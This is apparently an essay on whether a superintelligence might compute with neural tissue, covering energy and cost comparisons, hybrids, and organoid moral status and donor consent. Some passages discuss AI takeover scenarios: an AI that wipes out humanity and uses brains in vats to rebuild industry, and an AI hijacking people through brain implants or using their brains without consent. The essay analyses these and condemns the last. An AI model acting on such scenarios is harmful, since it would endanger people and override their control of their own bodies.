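Tissue might also save energy. Hiroshima University quotes Brett Kagan, the chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, as predicting that "biological intelligences will show similar energy efficiency" to the human brain. His prediction can only apply to much larger amounts of tissue, because life support and electronics use nearly all the power in his company's current machine.

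The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), explains why it may be hard to match the brain's efficiency with other materials. A forearm used to send signals carries one bit if it can only be up or down. If an observer can tell 16 angles apart, it carries four bits, but this code depends on how the arm moves and may not work with another object. Chirimuuta argues that evolution had to economise, so it used as many properties of living cells as it could. A digital computer uses few of its materials' properties so that it can run any program, and it consumes more energy as a result. She concludes that a machine may need living tissue, or some new kind of hardware, to be as robust, adaptable and efficient as a brain.

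This is a good reason to expect efficient hardware to be hard to copy, but a weaker reason to choose neurons, because a designer with a power station might accept higher energy use in return for hardware that can run any program.

The choice might be different if electricity or chips ran short. In the online discussion of his work on brain efficiency, Cannell put the world's power production at under 5 terawatts. That much power would run only 250 million digital minds if each needed 20 kilowatts, but 250 billion brains at 20 watts each, not counting life support.

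The world also already has 8 billion human brains. If each does 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's central estimate, together they have as much computing power as about 230 million Rubin GPUs. A superintelligence that couldn't get more chips might have reason to use them, but it could not easily combine or reprogram them.

### Bostrom's ten digital advantages

In his 2014 book, Bostrom listed ten advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones. AI Impacts reprints the list, which the table below summarises.

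| Advantage | Digital mind | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of parts | about 2 billion cycles a second | at most about 200 spikes a second |
| Speed of signals | up to 300 million metres a second | up to 120 metres a second |
| Number of parts | can fill a warehouse or more | under 100 billion neurons |
| Storage | larger working and long-term memory | four or five items in working memory |
| Reliability and lifespan | precise parts that don't tire | tires in hours, declines over decades |
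| Editing | easy to change a setting and test it | difficult and risky to alter |
| Copying | as many exact copies as the hardware can hold | each new brain starts out helpless |
| Shared goals | copies can all want the same thing | members of a group disagree |
| Shared memory | copies can exchange files | people have to teach one another |
| New abilities | purpose-built modules for work such as engineering | general-purpose thinking for tasks evolution didn't prepare us for |

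Some of these advantages would shrink if the tissue were in a vat, because it would not have to fit inside a skull and a computer could supply extra memory or a module for engineering. Signal speed would still limit its size, but Bostrom calculates that a signal could cross a biological brain and return within 10 milliseconds if the brain were smaller than 0.11 cubic metres, about 80 times the volume of ours. An electronic system with the same delay could be as big as a dwarf planet.

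The storage comparison is also uncertain. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, a millionth of the 10¹⁵ bits that Cannell says its synapses store. The smaller number may be how much a person remembers, and the larger one how much the synapses could hold.

Digital hardware's ability to copy and share memory is harder for tissue to match. But Bostrom expects early brain emulations to have trouble sharing memories too, even though they are digital, because they would lack a common memory format, just as brains do.

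### Mortal computation

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton traces this difference to a choice about hardware. Digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing, but this lets the same model run on many machines. If one machine breaks, another can load the model's weights and carry on, so Hinton calls the model immortal.

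A designer could instead let a system learn to use the quirks of one particular piece of analogue hardware. This could take very little power, and the hardware would not have to be precise. Hinton has suggested that people might even grow the hardware. But what the system learned would work only on that device and would be lost when the device failed. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation, and brains work this way.

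Digital copies can also learn together. Suppose n copies start with the same weights, w, and each studies different data. If copy i works out that its weights should change by Δwᵢ, every copy can adopt the average change:

w(new) = w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δwₙ)/n.

Copies of a digital network can share what they learn by averaging their weights, because each weight does the same job in every copy. Two brains don't have matching synapses, so averaging them would be meaningless. A younger "mortal computer", whose knowledge is tied to its particular hardware, has to learn by imitating an older one, which Hinton describes as "a slow and painful process". He also says that backpropagation, the method digital networks use to work out how each weight should change, scales up much better than any known method for analogue hardware. He therefore thinks large digital systems are probably far better than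 biological ones at acquiring knowledge.

*Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence may need software that cannot be separated from its hardware, and that such systems have advantages in a world facing climate change. The first claim looks doubtful now that digital models have proved famous conjectures. The second is more plausible, but it holds only if the whole system, including its support equipment, uses less energy than a digital one.

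One of Cannell's readers thought mortality would be a minor nuisance, because engineers could build extra connections into an analogue chip to read its activity, then train a second chip to reproduce it. They could also transfer the knowledge to a digital computer once and make all further copies from there. Cannell largely agreed, but thought copying would get harder as hardware became more like a brain.

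Neural tissue is very hard to map and copy. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, of the cost of mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons. Running twenty electron microscopes for about five years would cost $200 million to $300 million, and paying people to check the traced connections would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. At the same cost per neuron, checking a human brain would cost $9 trillion to $26 trillion. AI could do much of the checking, but slicing the tissue for the microscopes destroys it, and nobody can write the resulting map into fresh tissue.

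### Brains in vats

In the discussion with Cannell, Byrnes proposed that an AI that had mastered synthetic biology could fill warehouses with millions of brains in vats, with robots to feed them. Each brain could be far larger than a human one, with coolant at 1 degree Celsius and a radio link to a robot body. Cannell replied that the brains would "take too long to train", and that the whole advantage of silicon AI is that it thinks faster.

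A digital learner can shorten its training by processing many experiences at once, but a brain can't shorten its childhood this way. A comment under *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* describes an image-recognition network that normally learns in 117,000 sequential steps. Researchers trained it in 3,000 steps by processing all the training data at each step. With enough chips to make each larger step as quick as a normal one, training would be 39 times faster.

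Byrnes answered that slow training would matter only in some scenarios. He often argues with people who think an AI would never wipe out humanity because it needs people to run the chip factories. He replies that such an AI could use brains in vats while it spent decades rebuilding industry. He accepted that brains needing ten years of training might be useless in other situations.

Byrnes has a point, because ten years is a long time only if something faster is available. But Hinton's distinction shows that his AI could not copy itself into the vats before its last chips failed. It would have to teach the new brains by example, and it could not be sure that they would adopt its goals. It would also have to supply sterile equipment and nutrients without the industry that makes them today.

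Byrnes also thinks larger brains could hold richer thoughts at once, and that no number of fast chimpanzees could do the science that one human can. Cannell would rather spend the same energy running a smaller model faster. Even if Byrnes is right, size doesn't favour neurons, because engineers can make digital networks larger too.

### Birds, planes and a thousand workers

A reader of *Brain Efficiency* compared brains to birds and AI to planes. Birds fly farther on each calorie, but planes can burn cheap petroleum and get from New York to London much sooner. The reader thought AI's main value might likewise come from being good at something other than saving energy. It is easy to give a computer more power or add a second processor, while adding a second brain to a person is practically impossible.

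Cannell replied that electricity is cheap but not free. He estimated that 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 brain-sized agents on about a megawatt, or 1 kilowatt each. Power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year per agent. Renting the hardware as well would bring the total to $5,000, or $20,000 with professional chips. These prices are old but good enough for a rough comparison.

Suppose a company needs 1,000 workers for a job that will last 40 years. It can copy a trained digital model 1,000 times, or it can train 1,000 pieces of tissue one by one. Let us make some assumptions, most of them generous to the tissue:

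- Both kinds of worker do the job equally well and at the same speed.
- Each digital copy uses 1 kilowatt, and each tissue 100 watts including life support.
- The tissue survives its training and then works for the full 40 years.
- Running costs other than electricity are the same for both while they work.

Over 40 years, a digital copy uses about 351,000 kilowatt-hours. A tissue that trains for T years uses 877 kilowatt-hours a year for 40 + T years. If electricity costs p dollars per kilowatt-hour, and each year of training costs w dollars for equipment, nutrients, staff and lessons, the tissue is cheaper when

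wT < p × (315,600 − 877T).

The table gives the longest training time for which this is true.

| Electricity per kilowatt-hour | Training costs $1,000 a year | $10,000 a year | $100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 29 years | 3 years | 4 months |
| $0.20 | 54 years | 6 years | 8 months |
| $1.00 | 168 years | 29 years | 3 years |

If training takes 20 years, roughly as long as it does for a person, and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the company should choose the digital model when training costs more than about $3,000 per tissue per year. If a year of training costs $10,000, tissue is cheaper only when electricity costs more than 67 cents per kilowatt-hour. For comparison, renting one of Cortical Labs' small machines costs $15,600 a year.

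The result depends heavily on how long the tissue lasts. If it could work for only five years after 20 years of training, the most the company could afford to spend on training would fall from $3,000 a year to about $220. Interest also favours the digital model, because the company pays for training decades before it saves any electricity. At 5 per cent interest a year, the original limit of $3,000 a year falls to about $640.

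A chip shortage would make tissue more competitive, and by much more than expensive electricity would. If renting chips cost an extra $15,000 a year, the difference between Cannell's two prices, the company could spend up to $33,000 a year on training each tissue. Byrnes similarly argues that, for present AI, the world will run out of GPUs long before it runs out of electricity to power them.

The calculation leaves out the energy used to train the digital model. If training took as much energy as Grok 4's did, 310 gigawatt-hours, each of the 1,000 copies would account for another 310,000 kilowatt-hours, which would roughly double the tissue's energy advantage. With a million copies, each would account for only 310 kilowatt-hours. Neurons therefore look best for a job that needs few workers, uses skills no existing model has, and stays the same for decades. If the job changed, the company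 could update the model once but would have to retrain every tissue. If the company needed the workers this year, tissue that takes 20 years to train would be a poor choice, however expensive electricity was.

### Rewiring a brain that already exists

Existing brains don't need 20 years of training to do what people already do. A superintelligence that wanted someone to diagnose patients or repair pumps could hire a person who knows how. Rewiring a brain makes sense only if the superintelligence wants it to do something else, and then much of what the brain has learned interferes with the new task.

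A brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, so a device that could change a million chosen synapses every second would need 23 days to change 1 per cent of them and more than six years to change them all. No such device exists, and today's implants stimulate neurons without setting the strength of any particular synapse. The superintelligence would also have to work out which synapses to change without slicing up the brain to map them, and keep the person alive while it worked.

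*Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) argues that a brain implant that does arithmetic would be little better than a calculator in the hand. It says that really merging a person with AI would involve rewiring every part of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense it was still the same person's brain.

Taking control of a person might be much easier than turning their brain into a general-purpose processor. niplav (2021), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, warns that an AI might hijack a person by sending signals directly into their nervous system, because human brains evolved to resist manipulation through speech but not through their neurons. The AI could then act through the person's body and use whatever they had access to, but it would not gain much computing power.

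With present biotechnology, chips are by far the cheapest choice. A company can buy one and load a trained model onto it the same day. Laboratories can grow small pieces of neural tissue but cannot train them to do useful work, and nobody can rewire a whole adult brain.

Far better biotechnology would probably make growing new tissue easier than rewiring existing tissue. Engineers could put the electrodes and blood vessels in place as the tissue grew, and they would have no old circuits to undo. Rewiring could still be better if the task needed only small changes to a brain that was already good at something similar, or if growing a new brain took too long.

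A tool that could set individual synapses would make rewiring possible, but it would also work on fresh tissue, so engineers could write skills into a new brain without years of training. If the tool could also read synapses, what one brain had learned could be copied into another, and tissue would no longer be mortal in Hinton's sense. Tissue would then lose two of its worst disadvantages, although it would still be slow. But anyone who could work that precisely at that scale could probably also build electronic devices that store data where they compute, which would remove much of the reason to use neurons.

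### Dividing the work between neurons and chips

A designer can combine materials. *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* (Barros, López Bernal and Scherer, 2026) proposes a framework for machines in which living neurons and an AI program share a task. Another program, the "orchestrator", assigns parts of the task to each and passes signals between them, but does none of the task itself.

A system counts as a hybrid in their sense only if it meets three conditions:

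1. The neurons' activity changes something the AI has learned.
2. The AI influences the neurons, either by stimulating them or through what happens to a body it helps control.
3. Both of them adapt measurably over time because of this exchange.

DishBrain would fail this test, since only its cells could learn. The organoids that balanced a pole seem to pass, at least briefly, because a program learned which training signals helped while the tissue changed in response to them. The system that played Doom would pass only if its neurons learned, and its published tests do not establish that they did.

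Barros and colleagues describe three ways to organise a hybrid. In adversarial mode, the AI and the neurons compete. For example, the AI might create patterns of pulses that get harder as the neurons adapt. In collaborative mode, they divide the work. In a mobile robot, for instance, the neurons might turn signals from touch and motion sensors into a pattern that shows when a wheel is slipping, while the AI keeps a map and plans the route. In codependent mode, neither can finish the task without the other.

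Their example of codependence is a search for the best sequence of drugs for a patient. The AI chooses a drug and a dose, tests them on an organoid grown as a model of the patient's disease, and uses the response to choose the next treatment. Each drug changes the organoid, so stored measurements from another experiment could not replace the living tissue. Experiments like this may be the best reason for a superintelligence to keep living tissue, including neural tissue if it were studying the brain. The tissue would be useful as the thing under study, even if it were a much worse processor than a chip.

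The case for the robot is much weaker. A program can also learn to detect a slipping wheel, so the neurons would have to do it better or more efficiently. Barros and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown a hybrid can do something that neither part could do alone. The main obstacles they list are that cultures vary, don't stay stable for long and exchange little information through their electrodes. One of their near-term goals is to keep a culture working continuously for 24 hours. They also insist that any claimed energy saving be measured across the whole system.

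### When the electronic part keeps growing

Even a successful hybrid of brain and computer might not remain a hybrid for long. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a hybrid would be insignificant. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy describe his argument in a 2015 survey, which a reader quotes under niplav's essay. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who supports connecting brains to computers, thought this would help people keep up with AI for only a couple of extra decades.

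Suppose a hybrid starts with its neurons and its electronics doing equal amounts of computing. If the owner keeps replacing the chips, and their efficiency continues to rise by its current 40 per cent a year, the electronics will do about 200 times as much computing after 16 years on the same power. The neurons' share of the total will have fallen from half to about 0.5 per cent.

A small share of the computing could still be an important one, as a pilot's is in an aircraft full of computers. But a slow part that everything depends on holds the rest back. If b is the share of the original working time that a task spends in the neurons, and the electronics become k times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

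1 / (b + (1 − b)/k).

When b is a tenth, even infinitely fast electronics can make the task only ten times faster. The neurons set that limit, which is a reason to redesign the machine. niplav expects something similar for people who work through brain implants. Once AI is better than humans at most of a task, the human becomes the bottleneck, and teams without a human may do better.

Chess shows that a hybrid of human and machine can lose its advantage over a machine alone. According to *Should The Future Be Human?*, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone for about ten years after a computer defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov. The programs then improved until the human added nothing. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the change may take longer in work that depends on knowing what people want.

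Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the outcome would depend on how people extended their brains. An addition that shared the brain's basic architecture and gradually became part of it might leave someone roughly human, with the same values. A program very different from the brain might change how the original brain worked. People who extend themselves this way might keep the biological part because it is who they are, even if a machine without it would think faster.

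## Whether hardware made of neurons would have moral status

Even if neural tissue were cheaper than chips, there might be a moral reason not to build computers from it. If the tissue could suffer, using it as a processor might wrong it, as cruelty wrongs an animal. Philosophers say that something has moral status when its interests count regardless of its usefulness to others. A dog has moral status and a pocket calculator does not, and the usual explanation is that the dog is conscious.

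In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth distinguishes intelligence, which is about what a system can do, from consciousness, which a system has if it feels like something to be that system. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that silicon can reason, but not whether the machines felt anything while reasoning.

A computer that simulates a chess player really plays chess, because playing chess consists of choosing moves, but a computer that simulates a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. If feeling is like playing chess, a program could have it on any suitable hardware. If it instead needs a particular physical process, as rain does, the material could matter for consciousness even though it doesn't matter for intelligence.

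### Consciousness as a property of living things

John Searle's "biological naturalism" holds that processes in neurons cause conscious states, and that these states are features of the brain as a whole, much as liquidity is a feature of water but not of a single molecule. A set of water pipes could have the same pattern of cause and effect as a brain, but Searle denied that the pipes would be conscious. His view does not imply that only brains can cause consciousness, according to EPFL's encyclopedia entry *Biological naturalism*.

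Seth uses the same name for the claim that only living systems can be conscious, though not all of them are. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive and corrects its errors, and that we experience its best guesses. Some of these guesses are about the state of the body, such as its heartbeat and temperature, and help keep it within safe limits. This would explain why emotions feel good or bad. The body's self-maintenance extends down to every cell, which keeps rebuilding its own parts and the membrane around them. A computer does not rebuild itself, and its software can move to another machine. Seth concludes that feeling probably depends on this self-maintenance, though he says his case "is not watertight".

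Seth's theory gives a good account of why our experience is so full of hunger, fear and comfort, but it is less convincing as an argument that nothing else could be conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the functionalist reply that self-maintenance may be a feature of our consciousness without being necessary for consciousness in general. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. For example, a robot could regulate its own temperature and power supply. Seth accepts this, but points out that the robot still would not produce its own parts. He also allows that something could be alive without being based on carbon.

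### Would experience survive a gradual replacement?

Functionalists think that organisation, not material, is what matters for consciousness too. Their best-known argument is the gradual replacement of a brain's neurons with chips, which Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, sets out in detail. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) His argument runs roughly as follows:

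1. Suppose a silicon copy of someone's brain has exactly the same detailed organisation but feels nothing.
2. We could get from the person to the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job. The person's behaviour would never change.
3. Somewhere along the way, the person's experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. Sudden loss is implausible, because replacing a single neuron would turn rich experience into none.
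5. Fading is implausible too, because a person halfway through would be wrong about almost everything they felt. At a basketball game they might see faint pink, yet sincerely report bright red, even though they were rational and paying attention.
6. The supposition is therefore probably false, and the silicon copy is conscious.

Searle instead imagined that a patient whose neurons were being replaced by chips might realise in horror that they were going blind, yet hear their own voice say "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies that the patient's horror would need a physical basis. The remaining neurons behave exactly as they did before, and the chips do what the neurons they replaced did, so nothing in the brain could correspond to the new thought.

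Chalmers uses another thought experiment to argue that the copy would have the same experiences as the person. Surgeons install a silicon duplicate of one brain circuit, with a switch that puts either the original or the duplicate in control. If the material affected experience, flipping the switch back and forth might make an apple look red, then blue, then red again, without the person noticing. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading, although he later considered the fading argument stronger.

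The weakest premise is step 5. Healthy people are usually right about whether they see bright red or faint pink, but all of them have brains made of neurons. If experience depends on neurons, we should expect a half-silicon brain to be an exception. Chalmers says that the person in the middle has no malfunction, because every part does its normal job. Ned Block objects that this definition of malfunction assumes that only the parts' jobs matter, which is the point in dispute.

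Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, suggests a way to avoid both sudden loss and fading. Suppose each experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the thing producing it still counts as a brain. It would then become indeterminate whether the person was having the original experience or none at all, but they would never see faint pink. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, doubt that consciousness can be indeterminate in this way, and Mogensen regards the assumption about whole-brain patterns as the main weakness of the reply.

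The replacement argument gives us some reason to think that a faithful electronic copy of a person would be conscious. But it applies only to a machine with the same detailed organisation as a conscious brain, so it is much more relevant to brain emulations than to today's AI models.

### A digital mind, a living mind and a mixture

On a functionalist view, a superintelligence could be conscious whether it was digital or made of neurons, depending on how it was organised. Its intelligence would not be enough to show that it was conscious, since a system might solve problems without the organisation that consciousness requires.

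On Seth's view, a superintelligence running on ordinary chips would feel nothing, however clever it was. One made of neurons would meet his requirement of being alive, but that might not be enough for it to feel anything. Searle's view has similar implications, except that it would allow a non-living machine to feel if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

A system made of neurons is at least as likely to be conscious as a system of chips with the same organisation. Functionalists would say that either both are conscious or neither is, while biological naturalists would consider only the living one a serious candidate. Someone who is unsure which theory is right therefore has a moral reason to prefer chips. In practice the two systems would probably be organised differently, so a sophisticated digital mind could still be a more serious moral concern than a simple culture of neurons.

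A hybrid is harder to judge because the part that does most of the thinking might not be the part that feels. In the earlier example of a hybrid whose owner keeps upgrading its chips, the neurons eventually do only 0.5 per cent of the computing. If biological naturalism is right, they could still have all of the experience. The hybrid's reports about its experience might not help, since the electronic part could be producing them. A hybrid that includes a person has moral status whichever theory is right.

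### Why human neurons are not enough

Human neurons don't seem to be enough for consciousness, so they may not deserve special treatment just because they are human. Most of our neurons, 69 billion of them, are in the cerebellum, which seems to contribute little to experience. People born without a cerebellum have trouble with movement and sometimes with speech and thinking, but they are plainly conscious.

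Consciousness seems to depend largely on how neurons connect. In the cerebellum, many similar circuits work side by side with little communication between them. The cortex has many loops, both between its own regions and with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to it.

*Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* also rejects the idea that human neurons confer moral status on their own. Brain tissue that a surgeon removes from a patient contains human neurons, but we don't consider it a second patient. The number of neurons is a poor guide too. Modern organoids can contain one to two million, about as many as a honeybee's brain, and many scientists now think bees may be able to feel. But an organoid's neurons, unlike a bee's, don't form a working brain that controls a body.

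### Three theories and three pieces of tissue

Scientists disagree about what makes a brain conscious, so we have to consider what different theories imply. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when it is shared widely among a mind's many specialised processes. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a physical structure of cause and effect. Roughly, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts, acting together, affect one another in ways they could not if the system were divided. On this theory, a network in which signals only travel forward has no consciousness, while one with the right kind of loops has some, whatever it is made of.

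The table applies these two theories and Seth's view to neural tissue.

| Theory | Flat culture | Organoid | Brain-sized tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | no, because it has no specialised regions to share information | no, because it lacks long-range connections between regions | possible, if it has such regions and connections |
| Integrated information | perhaps slightly, because its neurons form loops | perhaps, if its activity is complex enough | depends on the wiring |
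| Seth's biological naturalism | unlikely, because its cells are alive but have no body to regulate | unlikely, but an open question | more likely, especially if it has to keep a body alive |

The entries for organoids under the first two theories follow *Animus*, a paper about putting human brain tissue into animals. The other entries are inferences from what each theory requires.

Integrated information theory gives the most generous answers, but nobody can check them by calculation. A simple version of the calculation compares every way of cutting the system in two. A system with n parts has

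2^(n−1) − 1

such cuts. For only 300 neurons that is about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and even a small culture has hundreds of times as many neurons. The theory also suggests that a large machine might not be a single subject. If 16,000 organoids exchanged only a few signals through electrodes, they might have 16,000 tiny experiences instead of one large one.

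Seth's theory emphasizes a different feature, whether a system's survival depends on its own activity. The cultures that played Pong had nothing at stake in the game, because pumps or technicians fed them regardless of what they did. If an engineer made a culture's supply of nutrients depend on its activity, the culture would be closer to the conditions that Seth associates with feeling. That change might matter more morally than giving the culture a harder game.

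Most researchers think present organoids are not conscious. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), the report of a conference at Asilomar, gives several reasons. Organoids lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that seem essential to consciousness in mammals. Unless researchers transplant them, they also have no sense organs, no way to move and no internal environment to regulate. Closed loops give cultures a crude substitute for senses and movement, so these reasons are slightly weaker for a biological computer than for an organoid that only sits in a dish.

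One dissenter, the biologist Alysson Muotri, thinks organoids may already be conscious in "their own way", according to Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* describes six-month-old organoids whose electrical activity resembled that of a fetus in mid to late pregnancy. But similar activity doesn't show that an organoid feels anything, especially since scientists are unsure when a fetus begins to feel.

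The possibility of moral status would be harder to dismiss for larger tissue. Researchers can already join organoids that resemble different brain regions into "assembloids". The legal scholar Hank Greely told Stanford Law School that an assembloid of 20 carefully chosen organoids could be about the size of a mouse brain, and we are fairly sure that mice feel pain. At two million neurons each, 20 organoids would have 40 million, compared with 70 million in a mouse brain. After a severe brain injury, islands of a patient's cortex can survive without any connection to the outside world. Nobody knows whether these islands are conscious, and brain-sized human tissue would raise the same problem.

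### When to take precautions

*Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* argues that the ordinary rules for stem-cell research would be enough until an organoid becomes conscious, when researchers should face tighter restrictions. The brain has no pain receptors, but the paper points out that an organoid might suffer in other ways, for instance from a lack of sensory input. *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* takes the stricter position that it would be wrong to experiment on a conscious organoid merely as a means to knowledge. Using one merely as a processor would be even harder to defend.

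These rules are difficult to apply when nobody can tell where sentience begins. Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) calls something a "sentience candidate" if there is a realistic possibility that it can feel, and if we know enough to identify risks to its welfare and take precautions. Birch proposes that an organoid should become a candidate if it grows, or connects to, a working brainstem that controls arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. The precautions should then be proportionate to the risk, and he wants ordinary citizens to help decide what is proportionate.

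A brainstem is a sensible warning sign because some scientists think that structures there are enough for basic feelings. But relying on this sign could miss conscious tissue in a computer. An engineer who needed only a processor would have no reason to include a brainstem, and according to integrated information theory, a large block of cortex without one might still be conscious.

Participants at Asilomar proposed that some combination of size, complexity and function should trigger a compulsory ethical review. They also suggested comparing organoids with simple animals that can evidently feel, and looking for sustained rhythms or signs that the tissue represents its own internal state. Their approach would cover more cases than Birch's rule, but nobody has yet chosen the thresholds.

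Even a very low probability that a culture can feel could matter if companies used enough cultures. Using Cortical Labs' present machines to match the number of neurons in one human brain would take nearly 900,000 new cultures a year. If one culture of this kind can suffer, most of the others probably can too, so there would be a small chance of wronging a very large number of them.

### Guidelines and opinions

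The International Society for Stem Cell Research sorts experiments by the level of review they need, from reporting to prohibition. In its 2021 guidelines, the society saw no evidence that brain organoids were conscious or could feel pain, so it did not call for specialised review on those grounds. It asked researchers to watch for problems as organoids became more complex. The Asilomar report notes that the society has substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years, and that some participants doubted it had the expertise to judge sentience.

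In *The need for a global effort* (November 2025), Pașca, Arlotta and 15 colleagues, including Greely and Godfrey-Smith, called for a permanent international process to monitor and advise the field. Days later, seventy scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers met at Asilomar. The 2025 Asilomar Conference (2026) listed experimental biocomputing among the uses that raise questions existing oversight cannot handle. Participants agreed that the field needs continuous monitoring, better communication with the public, and guidance that anticipates problems, but they did not settle who should run the system or pay for it.

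Surveys suggest that consciousness is not most people's main worry about brain organoids. Inarimori, Kataoka and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of what scientists, patients, donors and the public think in *Human brain organoids and stakeholders' attitudes*. Scientists tended to doubt that organoids would ever be conscious, or that consciousness would change the organoids' moral status. Three of the studies covered scientists. One surveyed 184 researchers at a conference in China, whose views on consciousness varied, and the other two interviewed only 21 and 24 people. In a Japanese survey of 326 members of the public, unexpected risks, commercialisation and reproductive cloning all caused more concern than consciousness.

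The public also disagrees about how much consciousness matters. In a US study of 2,095 people, support for organoid research did not depend on how conscious the organoids were supposed to be. But in an experiment with 357 people, mostly from English-speaking countries, the possibility of pain or visual experience did affect moral judgements. About a quarter of the participants in that experiment failed a test of whether they had understood the scenario, so surveys may be a poor guide to what people would think after learning more, and they can't be used to determine whether an organoid feels anything.

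### Cells from donors

Even if a culture of neurons feels nothing, using it could wrong the person whose cells it came from. Donors often give broad consent, which covers many future uses of their cells. Someone who gave a blood sample for medical research might not expect a company to turn it into neurons and rent them out to play video games. The neurons would carry the donor's genes, though not their memories, and a stem-cell line can supply new cultures for years.

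Inarimori and colleagues report that in another Japanese survey, also of 326 people, 36 per cent rejected broad consent when they learned that researchers might use their cells to make brain organoids. Another 37 per cent said it would depend on the circumstances, so at most 27 per cent accepted it without conditions. In a US study of 67 donors and parents of child donors, most accepted broad consent for health research. Neither study shows that donors would agree to their cells being used for computing, which offers patients no obvious benefit.

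Companies could ask donors for permission to use their cells specifically in computers. For cells already in storage, they might have to contact the donors again or leave those cells out. Another approach, dynamic consent, keeps donors informed and lets them change their choices as new uses appear. Donors can also consent to a system of oversight that decides which projects to allow, which the researchers surveyed in China preferred to broad consent. An oversight system is easier to run, but it might not satisfy people who want to know about each use in advance. Withdrawing consent is difficult under any system because a company may have sent copies of the cells to many laboratories.

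### Brains that already belong to someone

Using an existing person's brain as hardware is much more clearly wrong, and we don't need a theory of consciousness to see why. People are conscious, have plans and need their brains to carry them out. Rewiring someone's brain without permission could destroy their memories, change what they care about or end their life as the person they were.

Using a person's brain for computing without their consent would be wrong even if it did no lasting damage. If a superintelligence used part of someone's brain while they slept, caused no pain and restored every synapse by morning, it would still have taken control of their body. The value of the computing would not justify this, just as a hospital may not take a healthy person's kidney even if another patient needs it.

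Some people might volunteer, perhaps for money or to enhance their own abilities. Their consent would count only if they understood the risks and could stop. It is difficult to ensure that they could stop if the procedure changes the brain they would use to make that decision. A superintelligence that could rewire someone's brain could also make them want to continue, so their agreement afterwards would not show that they had chosen freely.
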